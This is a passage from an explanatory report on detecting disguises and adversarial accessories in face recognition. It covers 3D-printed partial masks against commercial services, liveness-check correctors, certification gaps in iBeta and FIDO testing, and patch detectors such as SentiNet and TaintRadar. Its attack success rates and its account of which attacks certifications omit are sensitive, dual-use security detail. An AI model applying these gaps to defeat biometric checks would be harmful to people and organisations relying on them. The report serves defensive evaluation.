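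The main test used 853 pictures of 635 disguised people, most of them made up by professional make-up artists, and 719 pictures of undisguised people. Over five rounds, each with different people held back for testing, APCER averaged 6.84% and BPCER 11.10%. An existing general-purpose detector had about 14% for both. APCER ranged from 4.51% to 10.90% between rounds, so the result depends on who is in the test. The pictures came from the web, and some of the undisguised ones came from collections with no disguised people, so the network may have learned some differences between the sources as well as between the faces.

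A detector that rejects one genuine face in nine would be hard to use at a busy door. Screening for adversarial accessories creates the same difficulty, because an attacker can put an adversarial pattern on ordinary plastic frames, and a detector that treats all boldly patterned glasses as a disguise will also reject genuine users who wear them.

### 3D-printed partial masks against commercial systems

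Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether commercial systems stop a living attacker. They 3D-printed a piece, shaped and coloured like part of a face, that covers the area around the eyes and nose and leaves the rest of the face bare. They designed it to make a recognition model identify the wearer as a chosen victim, and gave it a realistic shape so that it would not stand out in colour, depth or infrared images.

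The team made 50 pairs of attacker and victim and printed a piece for each. They first tested the pieces on commercial recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent. Without the piece, the attackers had average similarity scores of about 22%, 9% and 24% with their victims. With it, the averages rose to 82%, 84% and 75%. The team had no access to the internals of these services, so the pieces worked on models the team had not designed them against.

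Yang and colleagues, who were mainly interested in passive checks, then submitted images of the wearers to four anti-spoofing services: SenseID, Tencent, Aliyun and FaceID, a Face++ product unrelated to Apple's Face ID. Finally, they tested two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access-control systems with colour, depth and infrared cameras. They did not disclose the manufacturers, and they gave the services and devices neutral labels.

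| Target | What the attacker had to pass | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service D-1 | Anti-spoofing | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Service D-2 | Anti-spoofing | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Service D-3 | Anti-spoofing | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Service D-4 | Anti-spoofing | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Device S-1 | Anti-spoofing and recognition | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Device S-2 | Anti-spoofing and recognition | 6 of 10 | 60% |
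| Device S-3 | Anti-spoofing and recognition | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Device S-4 | Anti-spoofing and recognition | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The four services accepted 183 of 200 submissions. If the printed piece counts as an attack, their APCER for this attack type ranged from 82% to 96%, and even 5% would be poor for a door lock. But Yang and colleagues did not report how often the services accepted the same people with bare faces, so we can't tell whether the piece made the services more likely to reject someone.

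The device results are lower partly because the attacker had to pass two tests. For device S-1, the paper gives enough detail to separate them. The recognition model alone accepted 33 of the 50 wearers as their victims, and 23 of those also passed the anti-spoofing check:

$$\frac{23}{50} = \frac{33}{50}\times\frac{23}{33}$$

The check therefore stopped 10 of the 33 attackers who would otherwise have got in, or about 30%. That is a benefit, but the 70% who still got in are far too many for a security system. The paper does not separate the two tests for the other devices, and their rates are also uncertain because each comes from ten trials. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and seven in ten with a rate of about 40% to 89%.

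Depth and infrared cameras did not prevent these attacks in the devices tested, probably because the printed piece has the shape of a nose and eye sockets and the cameras detect a living face around it. The tests took place before the paper appeared in March 2023, and manufacturers may have updated their checks since. The tests still show that a system with several sensors can accept a living person whose face is partly covered by an adversarial object.

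### The check as a second model to fool

The wearer in these tests was a live person, so there was no need to make a false face look alive. An attacker may also design an object to mislead the liveness check. A check that relies on a neural network can make the same kinds of error as a recognition model. Adding one therefore gives the attacker a second model to fool, although that model has a different task.

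In *AdvGen*, Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023) measured how often altered prints and screen images passed as live. The ten anti-spoofing networks they tested accepted between 75.15% and 84.67% of the attacks. CDCN, the depth-map network that did comparatively well on unfamiliar data in the tests by Yu and colleagues, accepted 81.02%.

When Patnaik and colleagues supplied the image files directly, standard digital attacks fooled a detector in 75% to 100% of cases, but after printing they succeeded in only 23% to 41%. The AdvGen attack fell less, from 100% to 81.02%. An attack counted as successful if the anti-spoofing network classified it as real, so these rates do not measure whether the system would also recognise it as the victim. The attacks were also pictures of a face, not accessories worn by a live person. They are still relevant to accessories because they show that a learned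 check can fail on a physical pattern designed against it, even when the check's ordinary error rates are low.

Checks that performed well in competitions have the same weakness. In *AdvFAS*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested three published detectors with digital adversarial patches on two datasets of prints, replays and masks. The attacks succeeded in 73.6% to 100% of cases. The most resistant detector had won a contest for detecting realistic 3D masks but still failed on 81.21% of the patches in one dataset.

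### Correcting the check's mistakes

Developers can respond by training a check on adversarial images as well as ordinary attacks. This often damages its performance on everything else. Chen and colleagues therefore kept an ordinary anti-spoofing detector and added a second output, called a corrector, to the same network. The detector gives an image a score $f(x)$ between 0 for an attack and 1 for a genuine face. The corrector gives a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system uses the product:

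$$ES(x) = f(x)\cdot g(x)$$

The system accepts an image if the detector score multiplied by the corrector value is at least 0.5. Suppose a manipulated print receives a detector score of 0.9, which would normally be enough to pass. If the corrector gives 0.2, the product is 0.18 and the system rejects the print. For a genuine user with a detector score of 0.9 and a corrector value of 0.95, the product is 0.855 and the system accepts the image. During training, the corrector learns to push the product to zero when the detector has wrongly accepted an attack, and to leave correct scores unchanged.

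The formula can only make the check stricter, because $g(x)$ is never greater than 1 and so the product cannot exceed the detector's own score. The paper also presents a proof that the corrector can accept genuine users whom the detector has wrongly rejected, but this would require $g(x) = 1/f(x)$, which is more than 2 whenever $f(x)$ is below one half, and the corrector is limited to values between 0 and 1.

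A second proof allows the corrector to be wrong by up to $\delta/2$ and applies to images whose detector score is above $1/(2-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.4$, the corrector may be off by 0.2, and the detector score must exceed 0.625. A genuine user's product is then more than $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, while a wrongly accepted attack has a product of at most 0.2, so the system separates the two correctly. This result assumes that the corrector is roughly right about both images, and experiments are needed to test whether that holds for a new pair of glasses.

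In digital tests with patches, a detector based on the ResNet-18 network recognised 10.26% of the adversarial images as attacks without the corrector and 90.04% with it. Accuracy on images without adversarial patterns also rose, from 87.58% to 93.31%. With another network, Depthnet, the corrector raised the detection rate from 3.90% to 74.78%.

Chen and colleagues also tested Depthnet on real objects. Volunteers wore 3D masks and patches designed to fool ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, and the team took 1,555 images from videos of about ten seconds each. For a separate test with no living wearer, they printed glasses designed to fool a different anti-spoofing model and put them on a 3D mask to make it look alive.

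| Training of the check | Ordinary images judged correctly | 3D faces on volunteers detected | Glasses on a 3D mask detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 85.96% | 93.21% | 20.37% |
| Adversarial training | 8.70% | 92.55% | 89.34% |
| AdvFAS, with a corrector | 85.08% | 78.09% | 88.48% |

In the top row, the ordinary check detected 93.21% of the objects designed to fool a recognition model, without having been trained on adversarial images. It detected only 20.37% of the mask images with glasses designed to fool anti-spoofing. This suggests that detection depended more on which model the pattern was designed to fool than on the pattern itself. That conclusion needs some caution because Chen and colleagues do not report how often Depthnet would have detected the same mask without the glasses.

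The 93.21% figure seems to contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, whose printed pieces passed commercial anti-spoofing in 82% to 96% of trials, but several differences could explain this. The volunteers in the later test wore objects made with an earlier method by Yang's group, and these may have looked less natural. The detectors also differed: Depthnet misjudged about 14% of ordinary images, and a commercial service would probably choose a more lenient threshold to avoid turning away many genuine customers. Hundreds of frames from short videos of a few people are also weaker evidence than hundreds of separate attacks. Together, the two studies show that a check can detect a live person wearing an adversarial object, but not that any given product will.

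The corrector raised detection of the glasses by 68 percentage points but reduced detection of the 3D faces by 15. An operator worried mainly about living impostors would have been better off with the ordinary check in this test. Adversarial training did well on both objects, but its 8.70% accuracy on ordinary images would make it useless in practice.

### One detector for many kinds of attack

Researchers have tried to build a single detector for masks, deepfakes and adversarial patterns, because a company using a separate detector for each would have to maintain all three and decide what to do when they gave conflicting results.

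Deb, Liu and Jain (2021), in *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, found that existing defences were almost perfect within one category of attack but generalised poorly across categories. They attributed this partly to training one network on attacks that have little in common. Their system, UniFAD, covers 25 types of attack in three categories: adversarial changes, digital manipulation and physical spoofs. A clustering algorithm groups similar types, and the network learns shared features within each group and separate features for unrelated types. UniFAD identifies the category of an attack with 97.37% accuracy and takes about 3 milliseconds per detection on a graphics card.

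A network may also learn to tell people apart instead of attacks if the masks and deepfakes in its training data show different people. *UniAttackData*, a dataset introduced in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024), reduces this risk by including every type of attack for each person. The accompanying detector builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses written descriptions to guide its classification. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) describes a competition on the dataset that drew 133 registered teams. Thirteen reached the final stage, where the organisers ran the submitted code to confirm the results.

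Later work has added newer forgeries and more detailed explanations. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes UniAttackDataPlus, an enlarged dataset intended to replace outdated digital attacks with newer ones. In *UniShield*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a graph that links each type of attack to visible clues and used it to write 52,025 training questions with answers. They used these to train a model that handles both images and text to give evidence for its decision as well as a label. They report high accuracy and low error rates on their own benchmark. *MS-MFAD* (2026) still lists a lack of explainability as one of the two main problems of unified detectors, along with a failure to match the fine details of an image closely enough with the corresponding descriptions.

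Adversarial glasses do not fit neatly into these categories, because they are a physical object, like a mask, but carry an adversarial pattern, like an altered image file. *MS-MFAD* gives printed photos and 3D masks as examples of physical attacks, and deepfakes and face swaps as examples of digital ones. A detector that is accurate on each category may not be accurate on an object that combines features of several. UniFAD's 97.37% measures how well it sorts attacks into three categories, not how often it detects accessories on living people.

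It is still sensible to add adversarial accessories to a unified detector's training data. Developers could include videos of living people wearing adversarial glasses, hats and partial masks, and of the same people wearing ordinary versions of each. They would then need to hold back whole types of accessory for testing, because a detector that recognises printed glasses frames may miss a new type of accessory, such as a hat. Developers could also use checks that search for the adversarial pattern itself, which need not assess liveness.

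### Cameras that watch a crowd

All of these defences assume that a check is running. That is reasonable for a phone, a bank or an office door, where people present their faces to get access. An operator who films a crowd usually has no liveness check. People walk past without cooperating, so the system cannot flash coloured light at them from 20 centimetres away or ask them to blink, and their faces may be too small in the image for a reliable pulse or texture measurement. A person who wants to avoid recognition there usually has to defeat only the recognition model.

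In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face paint for people who are photographed in public by strangers and have no control over the picture afterwards. They tested stripes and chevrons that many people could paint on their faces against ten recognition models. In a simulation, one chevron pattern with a restricted choice of colours reduced the accuracy of the model it was optimised against to 3.7%. With the same pattern, TransFace, which has a newer type of architecture, was still 70.8% accurate.

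The team also took 1,120 photos of 20 people wearing three patterns. The paint worked less well on real faces than the simulations had predicted, although the simulations usually ranked the patterns and models in the right order. The recognition models had no liveness check in front of them. This matches the intended use, but the test doesn't show whether the paint would work against a phone or door lock that has one.

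People sometimes dodge face recognition in public to protect their privacy. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, treat the same techniques as privacy tools, and divide the physical ones into worn accessories, patterns projected onto the face, and changes to the surrounding light. They also point out that people may avoid even an effective method because of how others react to them looking strange. Painted chevrons, for example, may defeat a camera but attract the attention of guards.

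A disguise detector on a crowd camera would help only if its alarms went to staff who could look at the picture or approach the person. Rejecting the image keeps an attacker out at a door, but in a crowd it leaves the person unrecognised, which was the purpose of the disguise. Every false alarm would draw staff attention to someone who was only wearing unusual glasses or make-up.

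## What do liveness certificates test?

Vendors of liveness checks often advertise a certificate from an independent tester. One such certificate comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets requirements for login and identity products. Its *IDV Face Verification L1R1 Certificate* (2024) gives a success rate of 0.00% for attacks on a product from the company iProov, based on trials at a laboratory the association accredited. By contrast, the four commercial anti-spoofing services that Yang and colleagues tested accepted most images of living people in 3D-printed face pieces. The same product could produce both results, because a certificate covers only the kinds of attack object that the laboratory tried.

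### A standard without a pass mark

Most certificates cite ISO/IEC 30107-3, which contains methods for assessing PAD, rules for reporting the results and a classification of known attack types. The security of the overall system is outside its scope. A laboratory that follows the standard reports error rates such as APCER and BPCER and describes how it made its attack objects, but the standard sets no limit on either rate. Biometrics Security iTC (2023), an expert group, complained to the US standards institute NIST that the 2017 edition mainly defined what to report and gave little information about how to test.

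Conformance applies to the evaluation rather than the product. The clause, as reproduced by the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz, requires testers to plan, execute and report their work according to the mandatory requirements. An evaluation could therefore conform even if the product failed half its trials.

A laboratory testing a complete system reports the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attacks of one type that get past both the liveness check and the recognition model. Because a system that rejected everybody would have an IAPAR of zero, the 2023 edition added a measure that also counts rejected genuine users, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains.

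### Laboratory levels

According to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, the "Level 1" and "Level 2" on many certificates come from the testing programme of iBeta, a commercial laboratory, not from the standard. iBeta ranks attacks by the time, skill, equipment and money they take.

The table combines iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* with two less authoritative guides, Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* and *What is iBeta certification?*. The limits on false rejections and all the Level 3 figures come from the guides. The trial numbers are for tests of the liveness check alone.

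| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical face attack objects | Printed photos, images on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation | Custom realistic masks, animated deepfakes |
| Time per attack type | 8 hours | About 24 hours of work | Up to 7 days |
| Materials per attack type | $30 | $300 | No fixed limit |
| Attack trials | 900, over 6 types | 750, over 5 types | Set for each test |
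| Missed attacks allowed | 0% | 1% | About 0% or 5% (the guides disagree) |
| False rejections allowed | 15% | 15% | 10% |

iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes how such a test runs. The tester alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks, aiming for 50 genuine presentations and 150 attacks of each type within the eight hours. The people whose likenesses the laboratory copied were cooperative and provided high-quality photos and videos. This makes the test harder for the product in one respect, since a thief may have only a poor photo from social media.

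The 1% limit at Level 2 can be read in two ways. If it applies to all 750 attacks together, a product could miss seven and pass, even if all seven involved the same kind of mask. Its error rate for that mask would be 7 out of 150, or 4.7%. Unidata describes the limit as an APCER, which would apply to each type separately and allow only one miss in 150. The limit on false rejections is generous. A check that turned away 37 of 250 genuine users could pass, though it would cause queues at an office door.

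iBeta introduced Level 3 in 2025, initially for faces only, to cover sophisticated and targeted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The identity company Yoti was the first to pass, as Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reports. The attacks named there are photos, videos, masks and AI-generated fakes.

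Other laboratories use the same labels for their own tests. In Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*, "Level 2" means a CLR Labs certification linked to the European assurance level "Substantial". That test covers printed photos, screen replays and masks. A buyer who sees only "Level 2" has to find out who defined it.

### The FIDO Alliance's requirements

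The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, covers two programmes. One certifies biometric components, such as the face or fingerprint reader in a phone. The other certifies face verification, in which a user takes a selfie and the product compares it with the photo on an identity document. FIDO sorts attacks into three levels of difficulty:

- **Level A** takes less than a day, no expertise and standard equipment. The face attacks are printed photos, photos on a screen, and deepfake videos animated from a single photo.
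- **Level B** takes less than a week and some proficiency. The attacks include paper masks, videos on a screen, and deepfakes made from several images or video frames.
- **Level C** takes more than a week, experts and special equipment. It includes silicone and theatrical masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes.

The laboratory must use six Level A attack types and eight Level B types. It does not have to use any from Level C, so a product can earn a certificate without being tested against a silicone mask. FIDO sets no spending limit for face attacks.

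The laboratory makes one attack object of each of the 14 types for each of 15 enrolled people, or 210 objects in all. It presents each object ten times, giving 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. A biometric component passes the attack test if its IAPAR is no higher than 15% for every type (22 successes in 150 attempts), or 7% at the stricter levels (10 successes). For face verification, the limits are 7% for each type and 4% for all types together (84 successes in 2,100 attempts).

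FIDO also limits the false reject rate to 7% or 5%, depending on the programme and level. The laboratory must show that the upper end of an 80% confidence interval falls below the limit. The false reject rate includes genuine users whom the recognition model fails to match, so it is not the same as BPCER. The vendor chooses the decision threshold, but the laboratory keeps it fixed throughout the test, so the vendor cannot use a strict setting for attacks and a lenient one for genuine users.

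Face verification also has Levels 1 and 2, but both use the same attack tests. Level 2 requires 100 people instead of 25 in the tests of ordinary matching errors, and a lower rate of false matches.

The permitted error rates also matter because an attacker may get several tries. FIDO caps face verification at five transactions. If one type of attack succeeds in 10 of 150 attempts and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

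$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{150}\right)^5 \approx 29\%$$

Repeated tries with one object tend to succeed or fail together, so the figure is only a rough guide. In Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*, Paul Heim, FIDO's director of certification, called the programme "a balancing act" because vendors must find the requirements feasible.

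Vendors receive the recipes for the attack objects well before the test. Sharing them makes results easier to compare between laboratories, but it also lets vendors prepare for those particular objects. The laboratory may give its full report only to the vendor and FIDO, so a buyer who wants to know which 14 types of attack object the laboratory used has to ask the vendor.

In 2026, Biometric Update reported that version 5.0 of FIDO's face verification requirements adds test subjects at Level 2 and lowers the limits for false matches and false rejections. FIDO made these changes to align its programme more closely with NIST's guidelines. The reported changes concern recognition errors and include no new attack objects.

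Under FIDO certification, the vendor documents its protections against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documentation but does not have to attack the product. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, gives guidance on testing injection attack detection and leaves presentation attack testing to other standards, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*.

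### The NIST guidelines

In 2025, NIST issued SP 800-63-4, the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines for organisations that provide identity services. According to iProov (2025), which sells products to meet these requirements, the guidelines require PAD for remote identity checks at the second identity assurance level and for face verification at the second authentication assurance level.

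The second public draft required PAD for remote biometric comparison, with an IAPAR below 0.15. A system that accepted one attack in seven would meet that limit. Meier, writing for the liveness vendor FaceTec, objected that the limit was too lax and that the clause did not require compliance with a PAD standard such as ISO/IEC 30107-3. FaceTec has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the objection is reasonable. The clause did not specify the attack objects, budget or number of trials, and accepting 15% of printed photos is a very different result from accepting 15% of silicone masks. The figure comes from a draft, so buyers should check the limit in the final text.

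### Copies of a face and optimised patterns

None of the face attack objects named in these programmes is a pattern optimised against a recognition model. FIDO's are all photos, videos, deepfakes or masks that copy the target's face. iBeta's programme also uses copies. One of its Level 1 letters, quoted in Biometric Update's *Suprema’s BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD Level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta*, refers to simple methods for making "artefacts of the genuine biometric". The NIST draft clause does not address this. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers adversarial glasses by definition, but a laboratory can follow it without testing them.

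FIDO's rules leave some room for such a test. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology, and needs access to the product to do this. It could, for instance, choose a printer whose ink looks more like skin to the product's infrared camera. It could perhaps also propose glasses optimised against the product's recognition model, subject to FIDO's approval.

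Other rules make that unlikely. The laboratory must check that each batch of objects captures the biometric characteristic of the person it imitates. One suggested method is to try the object on a different recognition system with no PAD. A good photo should pass easily, but glasses optimised against one model may fail on another. The laboratory might then discard them as badly made, even if they would have fooled the product being tested.

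FIDO's two measures of security also fail to cover an attacker in adversarial glasses. The laboratory measures false matches by comparing the ordinary faces of different people, none of whom tries to deceive the system. FIDO notes that this rate provides no information about a dedicated attack. IAPAR does measure dedicated attacks, but only those that use copies of a face. The wearer of the glasses is a living impostor who tries to deceive the system without presenting a copy.

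### People who want to hide

FIDO's definition of a presentation attack includes attempts to avoid being recognised. iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing* likewise mentions people who conceal their identity to evade a watch list. FIDO's pass marks, however, count only attacks in which the system accepts the attacker as an enrolled person.

Testing only for impersonation makes sense for phone or bank logins, where a disguise that prevents recognition leaves its wearer locked out. At a camera that searches for people on a watch list, the same disguise lets its wearer walk past unrecognised. An IAPAR of zero is therefore no evidence that a system can detect dodging.

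A laboratory could measure how well a system detects disguises by recording its APCER for them, as Taraghi and colleagues did for make-up. The operator of a watch-list camera would need this result for each type of disguise that concerns them.

### The statistics of a clean result

Even for the objects in the test, zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ and the laboratory makes $n$ independent attempts. The probability that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

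$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. FIDO uses the same method for error-free recognition tests, but with 80% confidence, which lowers the bound to about $1.61/n$.

For the iProov certificate, the laboratory tested the product under version 4.0 of FIDO's requirements. If it made the 2,100 attempts that version 4.1 prescribes and none succeeded, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/2,100, or 0.14%, for all types together. For any single type, with 150 attempts, the bound is 3/150, or 2%.

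Both figures assume independent attempts, but ten attempts with the same mask are not fully independent, because a check that rejects a mask once for its texture will probably reject it again. In the extreme case, all ten attempts with an object have the same outcome, and the laboratory has only 15 independent results per type. The approximation is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 18%. The true uncertainty for one type lies between this case and full independence.

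The bound covers only attacks like those in the sample. The pooled figure of 0.14% applies to an attacker who picks one of the 14 types at random. A real attacker can choose the type that works best, or make an object the laboratory never tried. For that object $n$ is zero, so the trials cannot rule out even a 100% success rate. Another 2,000 trials with printed photos would not change this.

### Phones on sale

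A certificate for resisting copies is still useful, because a printed photo can unlock many phones. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don’t detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that this attack worked on 133 (64%) of the 208 phones that Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested since October 2022. The attack belongs to FIDO's easiest level and requires only a printer and a picture of the owner. The 64% is a share of phone models, so it cannot be compared directly with the IAPAR of one product.

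Most of the vulnerable phones run Android. iPhones generally resist printed photos because Face ID measures depth, and some newer Google Pixel phones also passed. Samsung's Galaxy S26 resisted the photos, but the S25 did not. Samsung tells buyers that its face recognition is a convenience feature, while some other manufacturers give no clear warning.

Banking apps and digital wallets no longer accept two-dimensional Android face recognition as secure authentication. A thief who unlocks the phone with a photo can still read text messages and send emails from the owner's account, which may be enough to reset passwords for other services.

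## How do checks for unusual objects on a face or sign work?

An unusual-object check looks in the image for the patch, accessory or marking itself, so it doesn't depend on whether a living person is wearing it. The same method can therefore be used for a door camera and a car that recognises stop signs. Most of these checks rely on one of two properties of adversarial patches. A patch affects the recognition model's output far more than an ordinary object of its size does, and its pattern often differs from its surroundings. A check has to use the recognition model to measure influence, but it needs only the image to examine the pattern.

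### Pasting the suspicious region onto other pictures

Some patches work on almost any picture. One well-known printed patch makes a classifier answer "toaster" when the camera is pointed at a banana. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this strength into a test. If a region taken from one image also produces the same answer in unrelated pictures, it is probably adversarial. The check works as follows:

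1. The recognition model gives its answer for the whole image. The software also runs the model on separate segments of the image and notes the two most confident other answers.
2. A technique called Grad-CAM traces the answer back through the network and produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most. The software keeps every area above 15% of the map's peak value, then subtracts the areas that support the other answers. On a face with a patch in the corner, this should remove the face and leave the patch.
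3. The software pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many now get the suspicious answer.
4. It repeats this with a region of the same shape filled with random noise, and records the model's average confidence.
5. It compares both numbers with those for clean images and raises an alarm if they fall outside the usual range.

Step 4 is necessary because a large region can change the answer simply by covering what was there. These invented numbers show how the two measurements work together:

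| Region | Clean pictures that get the same answer | Average confidence with noise instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 95 of 100 | 85% | Alarm |
| Small harmless logo | 3 of 100 | 85% | No alarm |
| Dog that fills most of the picture | 80 of 100 | 20% | No alarm |

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a standard classifier with a digital patch that covered about a quarter of each picture. The patch worked in 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those (98.5%), with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. They then filmed a printed patch next to a banana. The patch worked in all 541 frames, and SentiNet detected it in 93.7% of them. A majority vote over ten frames at a time gave the correct result throughout the video.

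The results for road signs were weaker. In this test, an attacker had altered the model's training data so that the model classified a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. SentiNet detected 85% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 13.1% of ordinary stop signs. The heat map for this model had only 12 by 12 cells, so the region SentiNet cut out was likely to include other parts of the image.

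### Removing the region and watching the answer change

Adversarial glasses can pass SentiNet because a pair designed to make one wearer look like one victim may not work on anyone else's face. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, ran SentiNet on 978 images in which digital glasses had fooled a face recognition model, and SentiNet flagged only 0.72% of them.

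Their own check, TaintRadar, also consults the recognition model, but it removes the suspicious region instead of pasting it elsewhere. For faces, it takes four steps:

1. It makes a heat map of the area that supports the model's answer and covers that area with the matching part of an average face.
2. It runs the model again and finds the 13 identities whose scores have risen most. The covered area had been suppressing them.
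3. For each of these identities, it maps the part of the original image that had suppressed it. It keeps only the part that all 13 maps have in common.
4. It covers this common part, runs the model once more, and raises an alarm if the original answer has fallen by more than 13 places in the ranking.

On a face without an adversarial patch, different features count against different people. The nose may rule out one person and the chin another, so the maps have little in common and covering their overlap changes little. An adversarial patch has to suppress all the other possible answers from the same small area, so the maps overlap on much of the patch.

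TaintRadar detected 73.42% of the 978 attacks with digital glasses, with a false alarm rate of 5.5%. Three of the researchers then wore printed glasses in front of a camera. One fooled the model in fewer than 5% of frames, and the other two did so in 94% and 85%. TaintRadar detected about 80% of the successful frames, which is much better than SentiNet's result on the digital glasses. A door that unlocks on the first accepted frame would still give the wearer many chances to get past the check, so the operator would have to reject the whole attempt once a few frames had been flagged.

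TaintRadar detected more than 93% of patches in most tests on general scenes, but patches on faces are harder for it to detect. A face recognition model relies heavily on the area around the eyes even without an attack. The heat map for an unaltered face therefore also covers a large area, which makes the difference between unaltered and adversarial images smaller.

These tests take time because the model must run repeatedly. On the same computer, SentiNet took 7.73 seconds per image and TaintRadar about 0.08 seconds. *Jujutsu* (2021) combines a test on other pictures with a repair stage that fills in the patch. When tested on patches that covered 7% of the image and were designed to produce different wrong answers, it detected over 97% of the attacks. After the repair, the model gave the right answer in over 80% of cases.

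A check can also use the activity inside the recognition model. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses the output of the model's first layer, where patches tend to produce dense clumps of strong activity. Earlier checks of this kind used a fixed threshold for "strong", which engineers had to adjust for each model and dataset. SpaNN instead applies a series of thresholds, and at each one it groups the active points into clusters and records the number of clusters and how spread out they are. A small neural network then analyses how these measurements change across the thresholds. The reported accuracy was at least 86.13% with models that locate objects and 96.64% with classifiers, regardless of the number of patches.

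### Sharp edges

Many early patches looked like dense coloured noise, with large jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use these jumps to find and weaken a patch without consulting the recognition model. Their method, LGS, calculates a gradient $g$ for each pixel, scaled so that the flattest point in the image has a value of 0 and the sharpest edge a value of 1. It then examines overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. Finally, it multiplies each pixel $x$ by a factor that is smaller where the gradient is larger:

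$$T(x) = x\cdot(1-\lambda g)$$

With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a gradient of 0.3 becomes $200 \times (1-0.69) = 62$. Any pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black, because the factor cannot go below zero.

Naseer and colleagues added digital noise patches to 50,000 pictures. Patches covering about 2% of each picture reduced a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11%, and those covering about 4% reduced it to 0.78%. With LGS, accuracy was 70.9% for the smaller patches and 69.37% for the larger ones. JPEG compression of the whole picture, an older defence, was much less effective. At a quality setting of 30, accuracy was 45% and 22.04%, respectively.

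LGS has difficulty with signs because white letters on a red background also have sharp edges, so it can darken them along with the patch.

### Entropy

Another way to find a patch is to measure how varied the pixels are in each part of the image. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$. Suppose a small window contains two equally common grey levels. Each has a share of one half, and $\log_2 \tfrac12$ is −1, so the entropy is

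$$H = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If the window contains 64 equally common grey levels, each has a share of 1/64. Since $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{64}$ is −6, the entropy is $64 \times \tfrac{1}{64} \times 6 = 6$ bits. A colourful adversarial patch usually has many different shades, so its entropy is high.

Other things in a street or office have many shades too. In the invented example below, the shades in each window are equally common, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

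| What the window shows | Grey levels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Painted wall in even light | 4 | 2 bits |
| Plain black sticker | 4 | 2 bits |
| Colourful printed logo | 32 | 5 bits |
| Leaves in sunlight | 64 | 6 bits |
| Colourful adversarial patch | 64 | 6 bits |

Leaves score as high as the patch because sunlit surfaces, shadows and gaps of sky produce many shades. A logo with several colours also scores high, and blurred edges and uneven light add more shades. Entropy depends on how common each shade is, not on how the shades are arranged, so it cannot distinguish a harmless picture from an adversarial one with the same mix. With a threshold of 4 bits, the check would flag the logo, the leaves and the patch. No threshold would flag the patch without also flagging the leaves. The check would not flag the plain sticker, which matters because Eykholt and colleagues fooled sign classifiers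 with black and white stickers.

Jedi, a defence from 2023, is designed to reduce these errors by using the shape of the high-entropy area. It slides a window across the image to make a heat map of the entropy, then discards scattered peaks. A neural network called an autoencoder fills in the gaps to recover the patch's outline, and the software masks that region. Jedi doesn't use the recognition model, so it can work with an existing one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and corrected up to 94% of successful attacks, though later comparisons found smaller benefits.

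### A region that does not match its neighbours

Leaves tend to have more leaves around them, whereas a patch usually has little to do with the surface it is on. *PAD* (2024) uses this difference. The name stands for "patch-agnostic defense" and has nothing to do with presentation attack detection, which shares the abbreviation. The method compares each window $A$ with a neighbouring window $B$ by calculating their mutual information:

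$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B)$$

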